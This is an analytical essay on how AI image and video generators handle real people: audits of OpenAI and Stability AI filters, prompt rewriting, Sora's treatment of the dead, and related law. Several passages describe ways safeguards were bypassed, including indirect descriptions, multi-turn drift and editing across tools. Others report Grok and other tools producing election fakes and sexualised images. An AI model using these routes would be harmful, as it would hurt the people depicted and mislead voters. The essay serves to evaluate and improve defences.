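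b / (2p − b) = 0.25.

With p = 0.17, this gives b = 0.068. OpenAI would then have made the same decision in 1 − 2(p − b) = 80% of pairs, which matches the published figure. The other reading would give about 75%. On these numbers, when OpenAI blocked a prompt, it also blocked the paraphrase 40% of the time (0.068/0.17).

Some agreement would arise by chance. If OpenAI had blocked 17% of requests at random, it would have blocked both versions in about 9% of the pairs with at least one block. The observed figure was 25%, which is clearly higher, so the content of the request mattered. For OpenAI and Stability AI, chance would also give about 9%, and the observed figure was 10%, so knowing that one company had blocked a request was almost no help in predicting whether the other would.

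Greene and colleagues attribute OpenAI's low agreement mainly to its rewriting of prompts. But OpenAI also treated identical prompts differently from week to week. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the 18 weeks, and only one prompt in all of them. Some of the disagreement between a prompt and its paraphrase may be the same variation, which would have appeared even between two identical prompts. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have had to repeat each prompt within the same week.

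Stability AI's agreement was much higher, at 96%, but a simple name list should also give the same answer to both versions, because the paraphrases kept the politicians' names. The high agreement is therefore no evidence that the filter would recognise the same politician from a description. Princeton's summary describes one of the platforms as blocking prompts by name. Only two prompts failed at Stability AI every week, even when it allowed nearly everything else. Both mentioned sex or sexual harassment, so a filter for sexual content may have caught them regardless of the names.

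The audit measured refusals rather than likenesses, so it does not give a leak rate. It also does not cover the pictures people requested during the campaign. For those, Greene and colleagues cite OpenAI's own count of more than 250,000 rejected requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the election. The results show that a single test of a commercial generator can go out of date within a week. Jacob Shapiro, one of the three researchers, recommends continuing public-interest audits, since platforms have no obligation to disclose their policies.

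### Rewriting as a defence

OpenAI's system removed politicians' names from far more prompts than it blocked. Before passing a prompt to DALL·E 3, a language model replaced the politician's name with a general phrase. Tim Walz became a "Caucasian male politician" and Josh Shapiro a "male public figure". Every prompt in the audit contained a politician's name. OpenAI blocked 17% of them and removed the name from about 99% of the rest. Most of the exceptions kept "Vance" as the first name of an unspecified man. A name therefore reached the image model in fewer than 1% of requests to OpenAI, compared with all requests to StarryAI.

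Rewriting thus stops the most ordinary way to get a politician's picture, which is to type the name and let the generator draw the face it has learned. It also doesn't need a complete list, because a language model recognises many names that nobody has listed. The user still gets a picture of roughly the requested scene. Greene and colleagues compared embeddings of the original and rewritten prompts and found an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 in every period, where 1 is the maximum. That score is a poor test of the safeguard, though, because removing the politician's identity, the one thing the policy is about, hardly changed it.

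When a system replaces a name with a description, the image model may still connect the description with the same person. In one example from OpenAI, the system for DALL·E 3 changed "Lebron James" to "a professional basketball player" and left the rest of the scene unchanged. OpenAI reports that the early version of the model sometimes drew public figures from prompts like this. Its red teamers also got images of public figures by only hinting at who they meant.

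OpenAI measured the problem with 500 prompts that GPT-4 had written to request public figures. In the early version, 2.5% of the resulting pictures contained a public figure. In the released version none did, but OpenAI had by then also added refusals, a longer blocklist and a check on the finished picture, so the improvement cannot be credited to rewriting alone.

Removing more detail when rewriting a prompt makes a likeness less likely, but it also discards more of what the user asked for. In a forum thread, *Why does the image generating API with DALL-E3 censor and replace names?*, a developer complained that the system had changed "Albert Einstein" to "scientist" in a request for a profile picture. An instruction to leave the wording alone had no effect, and the developer called the result "completely useless". Replacing the name would also spoil an illustration for a history lesson or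 a cartoon about a head of government, where viewers need to recognise the person. OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning. Some early rewrites, which it designed to make pictures of people more diverse, added people to scenes that had none.

An over-blocking rate doesn't include these losses, because the system refused nothing. A user who asks for a permitted portrait and gets a picture of a stranger loses as much as one who gets an error message, and may take longer to notice. A fair comparison between platforms would count both refusals and removed names. OpenAI and Stability AI had similar refusal rates over the whole audit, but OpenAI either refused the request or removed the politician's name before it reached the image model almost every time.

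### Can a better filter close the gap?

Defenders of prompt checks can reasonably reply that the argument from descriptions applies only to lists of words. Many current checks use language models, and a language model can work out who wrote *Waverley*. The filter can identify the person from the same details the generator uses.

Some evidence suggests that filters can catch descriptions as well as names. In examples accompanying *PC²*, a study of political pictures (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a vague description of a politician passed ChatGPT's filters but produced an anonymous man. When the researchers described the politician in plain detail, the filters blocked the request. A user who wants a recognisable face therefore has to supply clues that can trigger a refusal.

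Like a misspelling, a description leaks only if the generator can tell who is meant and the filter cannot. A filter that catches every description the generator understands prevents these leaks, even if it makes many mistakes on other text. Leakage therefore depends on the difference in competence between the two systems rather than the level of either. The invented figures below are for requests for the singer Dana Merrow from the earlier example, and assume for simplicity that the filter and the generator make mistakes independently at each level of detail.

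| Detail in the description | Generator draws her | Weaker filter blocks | Leaks | Stronger filter blocks | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| A little | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 20% | 8% |
| Moderate | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| A lot | 80% | 95% | 4% | 99% | 0.8% |

The stronger filter cuts leaks most when the description of the singer is detailed. It also blocks more requests that would have produced a stranger. At moderate detail, these blocks rise from 30% of requests (0.5 × 0.6) to 48% (0.8 × 0.6). If the policy forbids only recognisable pictures, they are over-blocking. For example, the filter might block a novelist's request for a portrait of an invented character whose life happens to resemble the singer's.

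The two systems' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Both learned largely from public text and pictures, so a clue too obscure for one will often be too obscure for the other, which should make accidental leaks rarer than the table suggests. A determined user makes leaks more likely, because they can keep trying until they find wording on which the systems differ. Choi and colleagues found that ChatGPT blocked all 240 of their political prompts as written, but indirect rewordings succeeded in 68% to 86% of cases, depending on the version. Those rates describe a deliberate attack on versions available in November 2025 and do not estimate how often ordinary requests leak.

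Comparing versions gives a rough test of whether stronger language models help. All the tests used the same image generator, with a different language model in front of it. The success rate was 86% with GPT-4o, 68% with GPT-5 and 76% with GPT-5.1. In a sample of 240 prompts, the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is too large to be chance, though the later rise might be. The rates show no steady fall towards zero. OpenAI may also have changed other safeguards between versions, which could explain part of the difference. In the same study, a layered defence that also inspected the finished picture reduced success from 86% to about 11%.

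Newer filters may do better than those of 2025, but generators are improving too. If Yang and colleagues are right about why DALL·E 3 had the best overall score on well-known things, connecting an image model to a capable language model makes it better at interpreting descriptions. When a company upgrades both its filter and its generator, both recognise more people, and the gap between them may shrink, stay the same or grow. Under most policies, the filter also has the harder task. It must recognise the person and determine whether the policy forbids the requested scene, while the generator only has to draw what the description suggests.

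One way to narrow the gap is to train the safeguard on the pictures the generator produces, as Yang and colleagues propose for a model that rewrites prompts. The model would rewrite a prompt, the generator would produce a picture from it, and the model would receive a higher reward if the picture was safe. It could then learn that a harmless-looking phrase tends to produce a particular celebrity, which general knowledge would not reveal. The model would need retraining whenever the generator changed, since a new generator may associate the same phrase with another face.

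Even a filter that understood every description perfectly would miss some leaks. A request for "a famous pop-star" describes no one in particular, and the user may have no one in mind, so the filter would be right to conclude that it identifies nobody. The generator may still draw a real singer, as the early DALL·E 3 sometimes did, because of how it was trained.

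## Public figures: a category without a fixed boundary

After a filter identifies the person a request describes, it must still check whether the policy covers them. Many policies have depended on whether the person is a *public figure*, roughly someone who is widely known or takes part in public affairs. American courts have tried for decades to define the term for lawsuits over defamation (false statements that damage a person's reputation). Their definition works fairly well in court but is hard to turn into a list.

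### How a court decides

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official who sues over a false statement about official conduct must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures outside government, and in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) it explained who counts as a public figure.

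Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine that promoted the views of the anti-communist John Birch Society falsely called Gertz a communist and implied that he had a criminal record. In deciding whether Gertz was a public figure, the Court described two kinds. An *all-purpose* public figure has "such pervasive fame or notoriety" that the status applies in every context. A *limited-purpose* public figure has entered a particular public controversy, usually by choice, and has the status only for the issues in that controversy.

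The justices gave public figures less protection because such people can usually get a reply into the news, and because most have sought attention and so accepted the risk of criticism. The Court ruled that Gertz was a private person. He had published books and served in civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and he had not tried to sway public opinion about the killing.

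Fame therefore reduces a person's protection in a defamation case, whereas a company that blocks pictures of public figures protects them more than everyone else. If anything, the Court's reasons support letting users depict politicians more freely than private citizens, as cartoonists have long done. A company may still have good reasons to block pictures of politicians, such as the harm a convincing fake can do just before a vote. But those reasons concern what the picture shows and when it appears, which the legal category was not designed to address.

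### Cases on the boundary

A court rarely has to decide whether someone is a public figure in general. Except for the very famous, it decides whether the person was one for a certain subject at a certain time:

status = f(person, subject, date).

Suppose a pharmacist runs for governor and then withdraws. During the campaign, American courts treat her like an official in disputes about her fitness for office. After she withdraws, a false story about her campaign would probably still fall under the strict standard used for officials, but a false story about her pharmacy probably would not. A name list can't distinguish between these stories because it stores only the person. If the company deletes her entry when she withdraws, campaign photographs of her stay online, and a generator trained on them may still be able to draw her. If the company never deletes anyone, the list fills with private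 citizens. Stability AI suddenly began blocking prompts about candidates shortly before the 2024 election. It blocked far fewer prompts about a group that included Joe Biden, who had left the race but was still president.

It is unclear how long someone who was briefly in the news counts as a public figure. In 1958 Ilya Wolston failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet espionage, and newspapers covered the story. A book published sixteen years later wrongly listed him as a Soviet agent. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), the Supreme Court held that he had never become a public figure, because he had not sought to influence any controversy. Two justices reasoned instead that even if he had been a public figure in 1958, he had since become private again. But in *Street v. NBC* (1981), a federal appeals court held that a woman whose accusations had led to a famous trial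 in the 1930s remained a public figure for that controversy more than forty years later. These cases don't set a number of years after which a company could remove someone from its list.

In *Rosenblatt v. Baer* (1966), the Supreme Court applied the strict rule to government employees who have, or appear to the public to have, substantial responsibility for public affairs. A town's planning director may therefore qualify when a clerk in the same office does not. Neither is likely to be on a list compiled from page views or search results. A generator probably can't draw the director from a name alone, but a user can upload a photograph, and a fake picture of the director taking a bribe could do a lot of damage in a small town.

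By the time of a trial, a judge has the disputed statement, evidence from both sides about the person's role, and time to deliberate. Even so, one federal judge wrote in 1976 that defining public figures was "much like trying to nail a jellyfish to the wall". A prompt filter would have to make the same judgement within a second, without that evidence and before the image exists.

### OpenAI's opt-out list

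OpenAI used to avoid most of these decisions by refusing broadly. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI (2024) said that DALL·E had guardrails to decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. OpenAI's count of refused requests before the US vote covered only Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, Tim Walz and J.D. Vance, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024). All five are clearly public figures, so the count doesn't show how the system treated people nearer the boundary.

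When OpenAI released image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it stopped blocking depictions of adult public figures by default. Limits on violence, hateful imagery and erotic content still applied, and public figures who didn't want ChatGPT to depict them could opt out. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, the software developer Simon Willison called the new policy "much more permissive than for DALL-E".

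Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can blur, and that OpenAI wanted its policies to apply equally to everyone. OpenAI's staff did not want to be "the arbiters of who is 'important enough'", so anyone the models could depict would decide for themselves. She also argued that broad restrictions feel safer than they are, because people rarely count the benefits lost when a company forbids something out of fear of the worst case.

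An opt-out suits the pharmacist well. She can decide whether to stay on the list after she withdraws, and OpenAI doesn't have to follow the news about her or judge how famous she is.

The main objection is that the people depicted must now opt out themselves. A writer at the technology site BGR asked where the list was, how anyone could join it, and why OpenAI had not announced it before releasing the generator. A form existed by October 2025, but people have to know about it, suspect that the generator can depict them, and repeat the process with every other company that offers one. Eligibility is also unclear. Jang described the list as open to anyone the models can depict, but OpenAI's safety document offered it to public figures, so someone who is barely known may have to convince OpenAI that they count as one.

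An opt-out also changes what counts as a leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of the living people a generator can draw recognisably would object to being depicted, and that 40 of them register. If the filter blocks every picture of those 40, the leak rate is zero, because the policy forbids no other pictures, but users can still depict the other 360. A company could therefore report excellent results for its filter while most of the people who would object remain unprotected.

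Sora, OpenAI's video app, launched in autumn 2025 with the opposite default for living people. Users could create a "cameo" of themselves and choose to let others use it. With this opt-in, OpenAI doesn't have to decide who is famous, and people who don't want to be depicted don't have to do anything. But it prevents most satire, since few politicians would volunteer for it. The app treated historical figures differently. After a dispute over videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Fortune (2025) found it unclear how OpenAI would distinguish a public figure from a historical one.

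### The policy in 2026

OpenAI's more recent rules depend less on who someone is. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) warns that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. It states that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people violate OpenAI's policies, whether or not those people are famous. Neither the system card nor OpenAI's October update on the midterm elections mentions the opt-out list, so the list's current role is unclear.

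The October update, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), added a rule that ChatGPT is supposed to draw a cartoon when a user requests a picture of election interference or one that may discourage voting. OpenAI aims to leave room for illustration and social commentary while making viewers less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence. A filter can apply this rule without knowing who is in the picture, and the rule covers an unknown poll worker as well as a senator.

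OpenAI has not published a separate recall figure for deepfakes of real people. Its April test pooled all categories of forbidden pictures, including violence and sexual content. Recall leaves out the benefit of rewriting requests, and the results show how much that benefit can matter. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the pictures drawn from adversarial prompts broke the rules, and the checks missed 3.9% of those. In a slower mode, where OpenAI trained the model to turn forbidden requests into harmless ones, only 6.7% of the pictures broke the rules, but the checks missed 12.5% of those. The share of all pictures that were both forbidden and undetected was almost the same in the two modes, at about 0.9% and 0.8%.

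### Fifteen well-known people at a protest

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how six image and video generators treated public figures. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), its researchers asked each one to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at the scene of a protest. The choice of scene kept the request fairly mild, so the results mainly reflect each company's attitude to the people. The published results cover these five products:

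| Product | Whom it would show, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Grok | All fifteen |
| Meta AI | Everyone except Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o images) | About half, including Vance, Harris and the candidates for mayor of New York |
| Gemini | Biden, Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo, after a change that month |
| Sora | Only people whose cameo the user had tagged |

Few of these pictures look like leaks. OpenAI allowed adult public figures by default, and Google appeared to have relaxed its policy with a new image model. Grok had few rules about public figures. ChatGPT's refusals are harder to explain. Some of the people may have opted out, or the protest setting may have triggered the refusals. The decisions may also have been partly arbitrary, as some of OpenAI's were in the Princeton audit. With fifteen people, each decision shifts a product's score by almost seven percentage points,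 so "about half" is only a rough estimate.

Grok and Meta AI both produced inaccurate likenesses of Zohran Mamdani when he was running for mayor of New York. He had become widely known only that year, and the models may have learned from older pictures. The set of people a generator can draw therefore differs from the set of current public figures, and it changes only when a company trains a new model. Requests by name may fail for a while after someone becomes famous and may still work years after someone leaves public life.

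Sora's results come closest to showing how a safeguard handles deliberate attempts to bypass it. The app refused ordinary requests to depict anyone without a tagged cameo, but Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, used more sophisticated methods to make videos of such people within a day of the app's release. Those videos were leaks because Sora's rules required the person's permission.

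### When the scene matters more than the person

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots on election fraud rather than fame. Its vice president Lawrence Norden described the method to Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers started from familiar false claims, such as that election workers stuff ballot boxes, and asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence. Most refused, but Grok first remarked that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity and then wrote the prompts.

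The researchers then gave the prompts to image, video and audio tools, and every tool produced some deceptive material. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the pictures included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. A rule about public figures does not apply to any of these, because an invented person is enough to make the false point.

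Some of the pictures showed real people anyway. Norden said the tools often added convincing details that nobody had requested, including government seals and actual officials. The early DALL·E 3 had similarly added pop stars without being asked. In both cases, only a check on the finished picture could catch the addition.

The researchers repeated the image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement in only one of the six generators. ChatGPT consistently answered the fraud prompts with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had sometimes produced realistic fakes. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. The other three had changed little. Ahmed gives examples rather than failure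 rates, so the results are better evidence of the direction of change than of how often each product fails.

One of these pictures counts as a leak only if it breaks the company's own rules. At the time of the first tests, election disinformation was apparently not on Grok's list of disallowed activities, so no check failed when Grok helped with such requests, and a more accurate filter would have made no difference. OpenAI, by contrast, prohibits election interference. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake government memo without a label marking it as fictional, but a faster version removed the label. That was a failure to apply an existing rule, and OpenAI had fixed it by October.

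The cartoon rule can also fail partway through a conversation. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, asked for a realistic picture of someone secretly discarding ballots. Gemini refused. ChatGPT first drew a cartoon, as OpenAI had promised, but later in the same conversation it produced a plausible photograph. A CNET reporter who had tried something similar got a refusal at that point. Each journalist's result comes from a single attempt.

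Rules also apply only within each product. In Ahmed's account, the video company Runway produced one requested scene without the detail that made it incriminating. The researchers then uploaded the finished picture to Gemini and requested a small edit, and Gemini restored the detail. Neither company's records would have shown the whole sequence, and Gemini had no information that another generator had just left the detail out.

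Two tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, come closer to measuring the risk to politicians themselves. OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures that spread false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). The result came out in late October, about a week after the cartoon rule. That rule covers election interference and discouraging people from voting, so an embarrassing false claim about a candidate could fall outside it. Realistic fakes of that kind would still be leaks, because OpenAI's April document prohibits political deepfakes of real people.

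In the other test, Google's Nano Banana Pro produced pictures for all 30 false claims it was given, about politicians, health and well-known brands (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). A check that worked only some of the time would probably have stopped at least a few of them, so the result makes it more likely that Google had no check aimed at such claims.

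### Grok and sexualised pictures of women

Fame matters even less to whether a sexual picture is wrong. From late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok's account there with requests to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Drawing on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women. Because users supplied the photographs, Grok did not need to know who was in them. A list of public figures would not have protected most private women in such pictures.

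*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the new limits X announced after a public outcry in January. Grok's account on X would no longer let anyone, in any country, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X would also remove posts that showed nudity without the subject's consent. But Grok would stop generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing only where such pictures were illegal.

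In June 2026, Wired examined hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent, according to a passage from the investigation quoted by Social Media Today. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the people shown included celebrities and a female US elected official, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. xAI, the company behind Grok, removed the links Wired had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

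Which safeguard failed is less clear. The removal of the links suggests that xAI regarded the material as forbidden, so hosting it for that long was a failure. But the strictest January promise concerned edits made through Grok's account on X, and these pictures were on a different website. Some may date from before the restrictions, although users had shared some of the links on X only days before Wired published its findings. "Dozens out of hundreds" is not a leak rate, because it counts public links rather than requests, and the links journalists can find are not a random sample.

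Because the restriction applies only in places "where such images are illegal", whether Grok should refuse also depends on the law where the user is, which the picture does not show. The same request can be a leak in one country and permitted in another. By then the company had a financial reason to care. In a filing before its stock-market listing, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

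### Laws that protect anyone identifiable

Two recent laws on sexual pictures define who is protected without reference to fame. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate pictures without consent. It covers any *digital forgery*, which is an intimate picture, made with AI or other technical means, of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". A person is *identifiable* if the picture displays their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a birthmark.

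For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must also prove that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in public what the picture shows. They must show that the publication caused harm or the publisher intended it to, and that the content is not "a matter of public concern". That last condition could make fame relevant again, because a defendant could more easily argue that a picture of a senator is a matter of public concern than a picture of a dentist. The Act also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

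The European Union added a ban to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, on AI systems that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. According to the European Parliament's summary of the agreed text, companies may not market a system for this purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent such use. While the American offence begins with publication, the European ban applies to the company that offers the generator, so the quality of the company's safeguards becomes a legal question.

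A detector that tried to apply these definitions exactly would have to establish several facts, and it can see only some of them:

| Fact to establish | Can the picture show it? |
|---|---|
| The content is intimate or sexually explicit | Yes, in most cases |
| The picture would pass as authentic (US law) | Largely |
| The person is real and identifiable | Only in part, because an invented face can look just as real |
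| The person did not consent | No |

The detector doesn't have to identify the person, so it needs no list of names or ranking by fame. An uploaded photograph is also good evidence that the person exists. A platform can leave consent to the person who asks for removal, but a generator has to allow or refuse a request before anyone can complain.

A company can avoid the question by refusing all realistic sexual pictures of people. Suppose users request 1,000 such pictures, of which 300 would show real people without their consent, 50 would show people who agreed, and 650 would show nobody real. A complete refusal stops all 300 but also blocks 700 pictures that neither law forbids. Many companies accept this because they don't want to offer sexual content anyway. A similar refusal for political pictures would be much harder to accept, because it would remove most satire along with the fakes.

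Even for sexual content, the two definitions cover less than what people complained about in January. The American law covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside it, even if it is realistic and humiliating.

Proposals about political deception still rely on the status of the person depicted. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US bill that OpenAI supports, would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Candidacy is easier to check than fame because candidates register with the authorities on a recorded date. But the bill would not protect the pharmacist who ran for governor or the planning director.

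## Deceased people: what changes when someone dies

Death should be easier for a safeguard to handle than fame, because it happens on one date and public authorities record it. It doesn't affect how well a model can depict someone, but it does change who may object to the picture and on what grounds. OpenAI's video app Sora, for example, required consent from living people but let users depict most of the famous dead.

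### Sora 2, from launch to shutdown

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. In the system card, dated the same day, OpenAI wrote that Sora would not generate public figures from text and would block videos of all real people except users who had agreed through the cameo feature. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its safety measures, repeats the block on public figures. Neither document mentions an exception for the dead. The nearest hint of one is the announcement's music rule, which blocks imitations of "living artists".

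Sora users could depict most dead celebrities from the start. The Guardian's *Legacies Condensed to AI Slop* (2025) found that the app exempted "historical figures", apparently meaning anyone famous who had died. Its feed showed Queen Elizabeth II swearing in a pub and Karl Marx shopping in the Black Friday sales. Other videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. Bernice King wrote that she felt the same about videos of her father.

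The exemption did not cover every dead person, and nobody explained why. *You can't libel the dead* (Silberling, 2025) reported that Sora made videos of Robin Williams, who died in 2014, but refused to depict Jimmy Carter, who died in 2024, or Michael Jackson, who died in 2009.

About a week after the launch, OpenAI said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block their likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) noted that OpenAI did not explain what counted as recent. The Guardian found no videos in the feed of Ozzy Osbourne, Matthew Perry or Liam Payne, who had all died within the previous two years, but Elizabeth II, who had died three years earlier, appeared noticeably often. A waiting period of two to three years would fit this pattern. So would a filter that relied on a language model trained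 before the three men died and so treated them as living. Neither explanation covers Michael Jackson, so OpenAI probably also blocked some names individually.

On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that OpenAI had paused depictions of King while it strengthened its "guardrails for historical figures". OpenAI again mentioned free speech, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Other estates could make the same request, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. King had been dead for 57 years, so OpenAI was no longer insisting on a recent death, at least in his case. Yet in December, *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, still described the opt-out as being for the recently deceased. None of these statements defined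 "recently" in years.

By November, OpenAI had also restricted videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers after protests from estates and an actors' union (Fortune, 2025). The non-profit Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, but OpenAI shut it down because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026).

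### Did the safeguard fail?

Under the system card's wording, every video of King was a leak, because he was a real person and a public figure who could not have consented. But when families complained, OpenAI's spokesperson defended depictions of historical figures on free-speech grounds, which a company would be unlikely to do if its filter had simply failed. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, points out that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after complaints from living celebrities, including the actor Bryan Cranston, but continued to allow depictions of celebrities who had died. Most of the King videos therefore followed OpenAI's intended policy, and the fault lay in the published description, which left out a large exception.

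OpenAI may have allowed videos of dead people because a living person can sue over a degrading video far more easily than a dead person's relatives can. Ashkhen Kazaryan, an expert on technology and free speech, told the Guardian that the policy was OpenAI's way of "dipping their toe in the water".

Some of the videos may still have been real failures. One showed King making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, which a check for racist content should catch regardless of who appears in the video. In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the checks on finished videos caught 96.82% of forbidden extremist and hateful material, so a small share would probably get through. The Jackson videos are harder to classify. They circulated in the same week that Sora refused Silberling's request, so users may have made them before a block took effect, or the block may have let some requests through.

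OpenAI's tests don't show how well the likeness rule worked, because none measured how often Sora depicted someone without permission. They covered sexual content with and without a real person's likeness, self-harm, violence, political persuasion, and extremism and hate. To build a test of the likeness rule, OpenAI would have had to label sample videos as forbidden or allowed. To label even one video of King, it would have had to decide whether the rule covered dead people.

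A test of the King block would also need to record when each video was made, because the same harmless video of him, made from the same prompt, was permitted on 15 October and forbidden two days later. An auditor who pooled videos from the whole month would mix results from before and after the change, so the leak rate would not measure compliance with any rule OpenAI had applied.

### Why death changes the rules

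In the United States, nobody can sue for defamation on behalf of someone who was already dead when the false statement appeared. A realistic fake video of Richard Nixon taking a bribe therefore generally doesn't expose its maker to such a lawsuit, as the same video of a living senator would. Laws differ in other countries; German criminal law, for example, punishes disparaging the memory of the dead.

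Nobody can ask a dead person for consent either, so Sora's cameos offered no way to obtain it. A few people leave instructions, such as Robin Williams, who took legal steps to stop anyone from using his likeness in advertisements or inserting him digitally into films until 2039. For most of the dead, a company can only ask the heirs, who may not know what the person would have wanted.

Free expression also matters more after a death, because historians, film-makers and satirists have to depict people who can no longer consent. If film-makers needed consent from everyone they depicted, they could hardly make a film about the Second World War.

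The *right of publicity* is the right to control the commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. In many American states it survives death and passes to heirs. A case about King helped to establish this. In 1982, after a company sold plastic busts of him without permission, the Supreme Court of Georgia, where he had lived, held that the right survives death and that heirs can inherit it even if the person never used it commercially.

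The courts developed this right for busts and advertisements, and it fits Sora awkwardly. Most users weren't selling anything, and OpenAI could argue that the app was entertainment and that its watermarks prevented confusion. Estates would also have to show that OpenAI was responsible, not only the user. A US law, Section 230, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, but American courts have not settled whether it covers videos that the company's own model generates. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, suggested in the Guardian that estates could point to Sora's homepage, which was full of dead celebrities and so in effect promoted such videos.

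### Seventy years, forty years or ten

Where the right survives, legislators have chosen very different terms.

| Law or proposal | Years after death | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 70 | In force, with added rules on digital replicas since January 2025 |
| New York | 40 | In force for people who died after the law took effect in May 2021 |
| NO FAKES bill (United States) | 10, then renewable up to 70 | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026, not yet law |
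| Denmark | 50 | A 2025 government proposal, with a planned start in March 2026 |

California's older rule covers merchandise and advertising, and protects only people whose likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. A 2024 law added *digital replicas*, which are highly realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance. Anyone who uses one in a film or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes at least $10,000. The law exempts news, criticism, satire, parody and, within limits, documentaries and biographies.

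New York's law applies to people whose legal home was in the state when they died. It protects performers against digital replicas in certain scripted works and musical performances, and restricts commercial uses of other well-known people. The state tightened its consent rules for replicas in December 2025.

The NO FAKES bill would create a national right in everyone's voice and appearance, famous or not. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2026 with a limit of 70 years after death, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). In the committee's text, published by the U.S. Congress, the heirs' right lasts ten years, and they can extend it five years at a time if they show that they made authorised public use of the likeness in the preceding two years. An estate would need twelve renewals to reach the limit. A family that only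 wanted to keep a relative's face out of public view could not renew, because it would have no public use to show.

The committee also added a procedure for registering rights in people who died in the ten years before the bill becomes law, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explains. That would not help the families who complained most publicly about Sora, because Robin Williams had been dead for more than eleven years, and King, Malcolm X and the comedian George Carlin had died much earlier.

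The Danish draft also covers everyone. It would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of them without consent, with exceptions for satire and social criticism.

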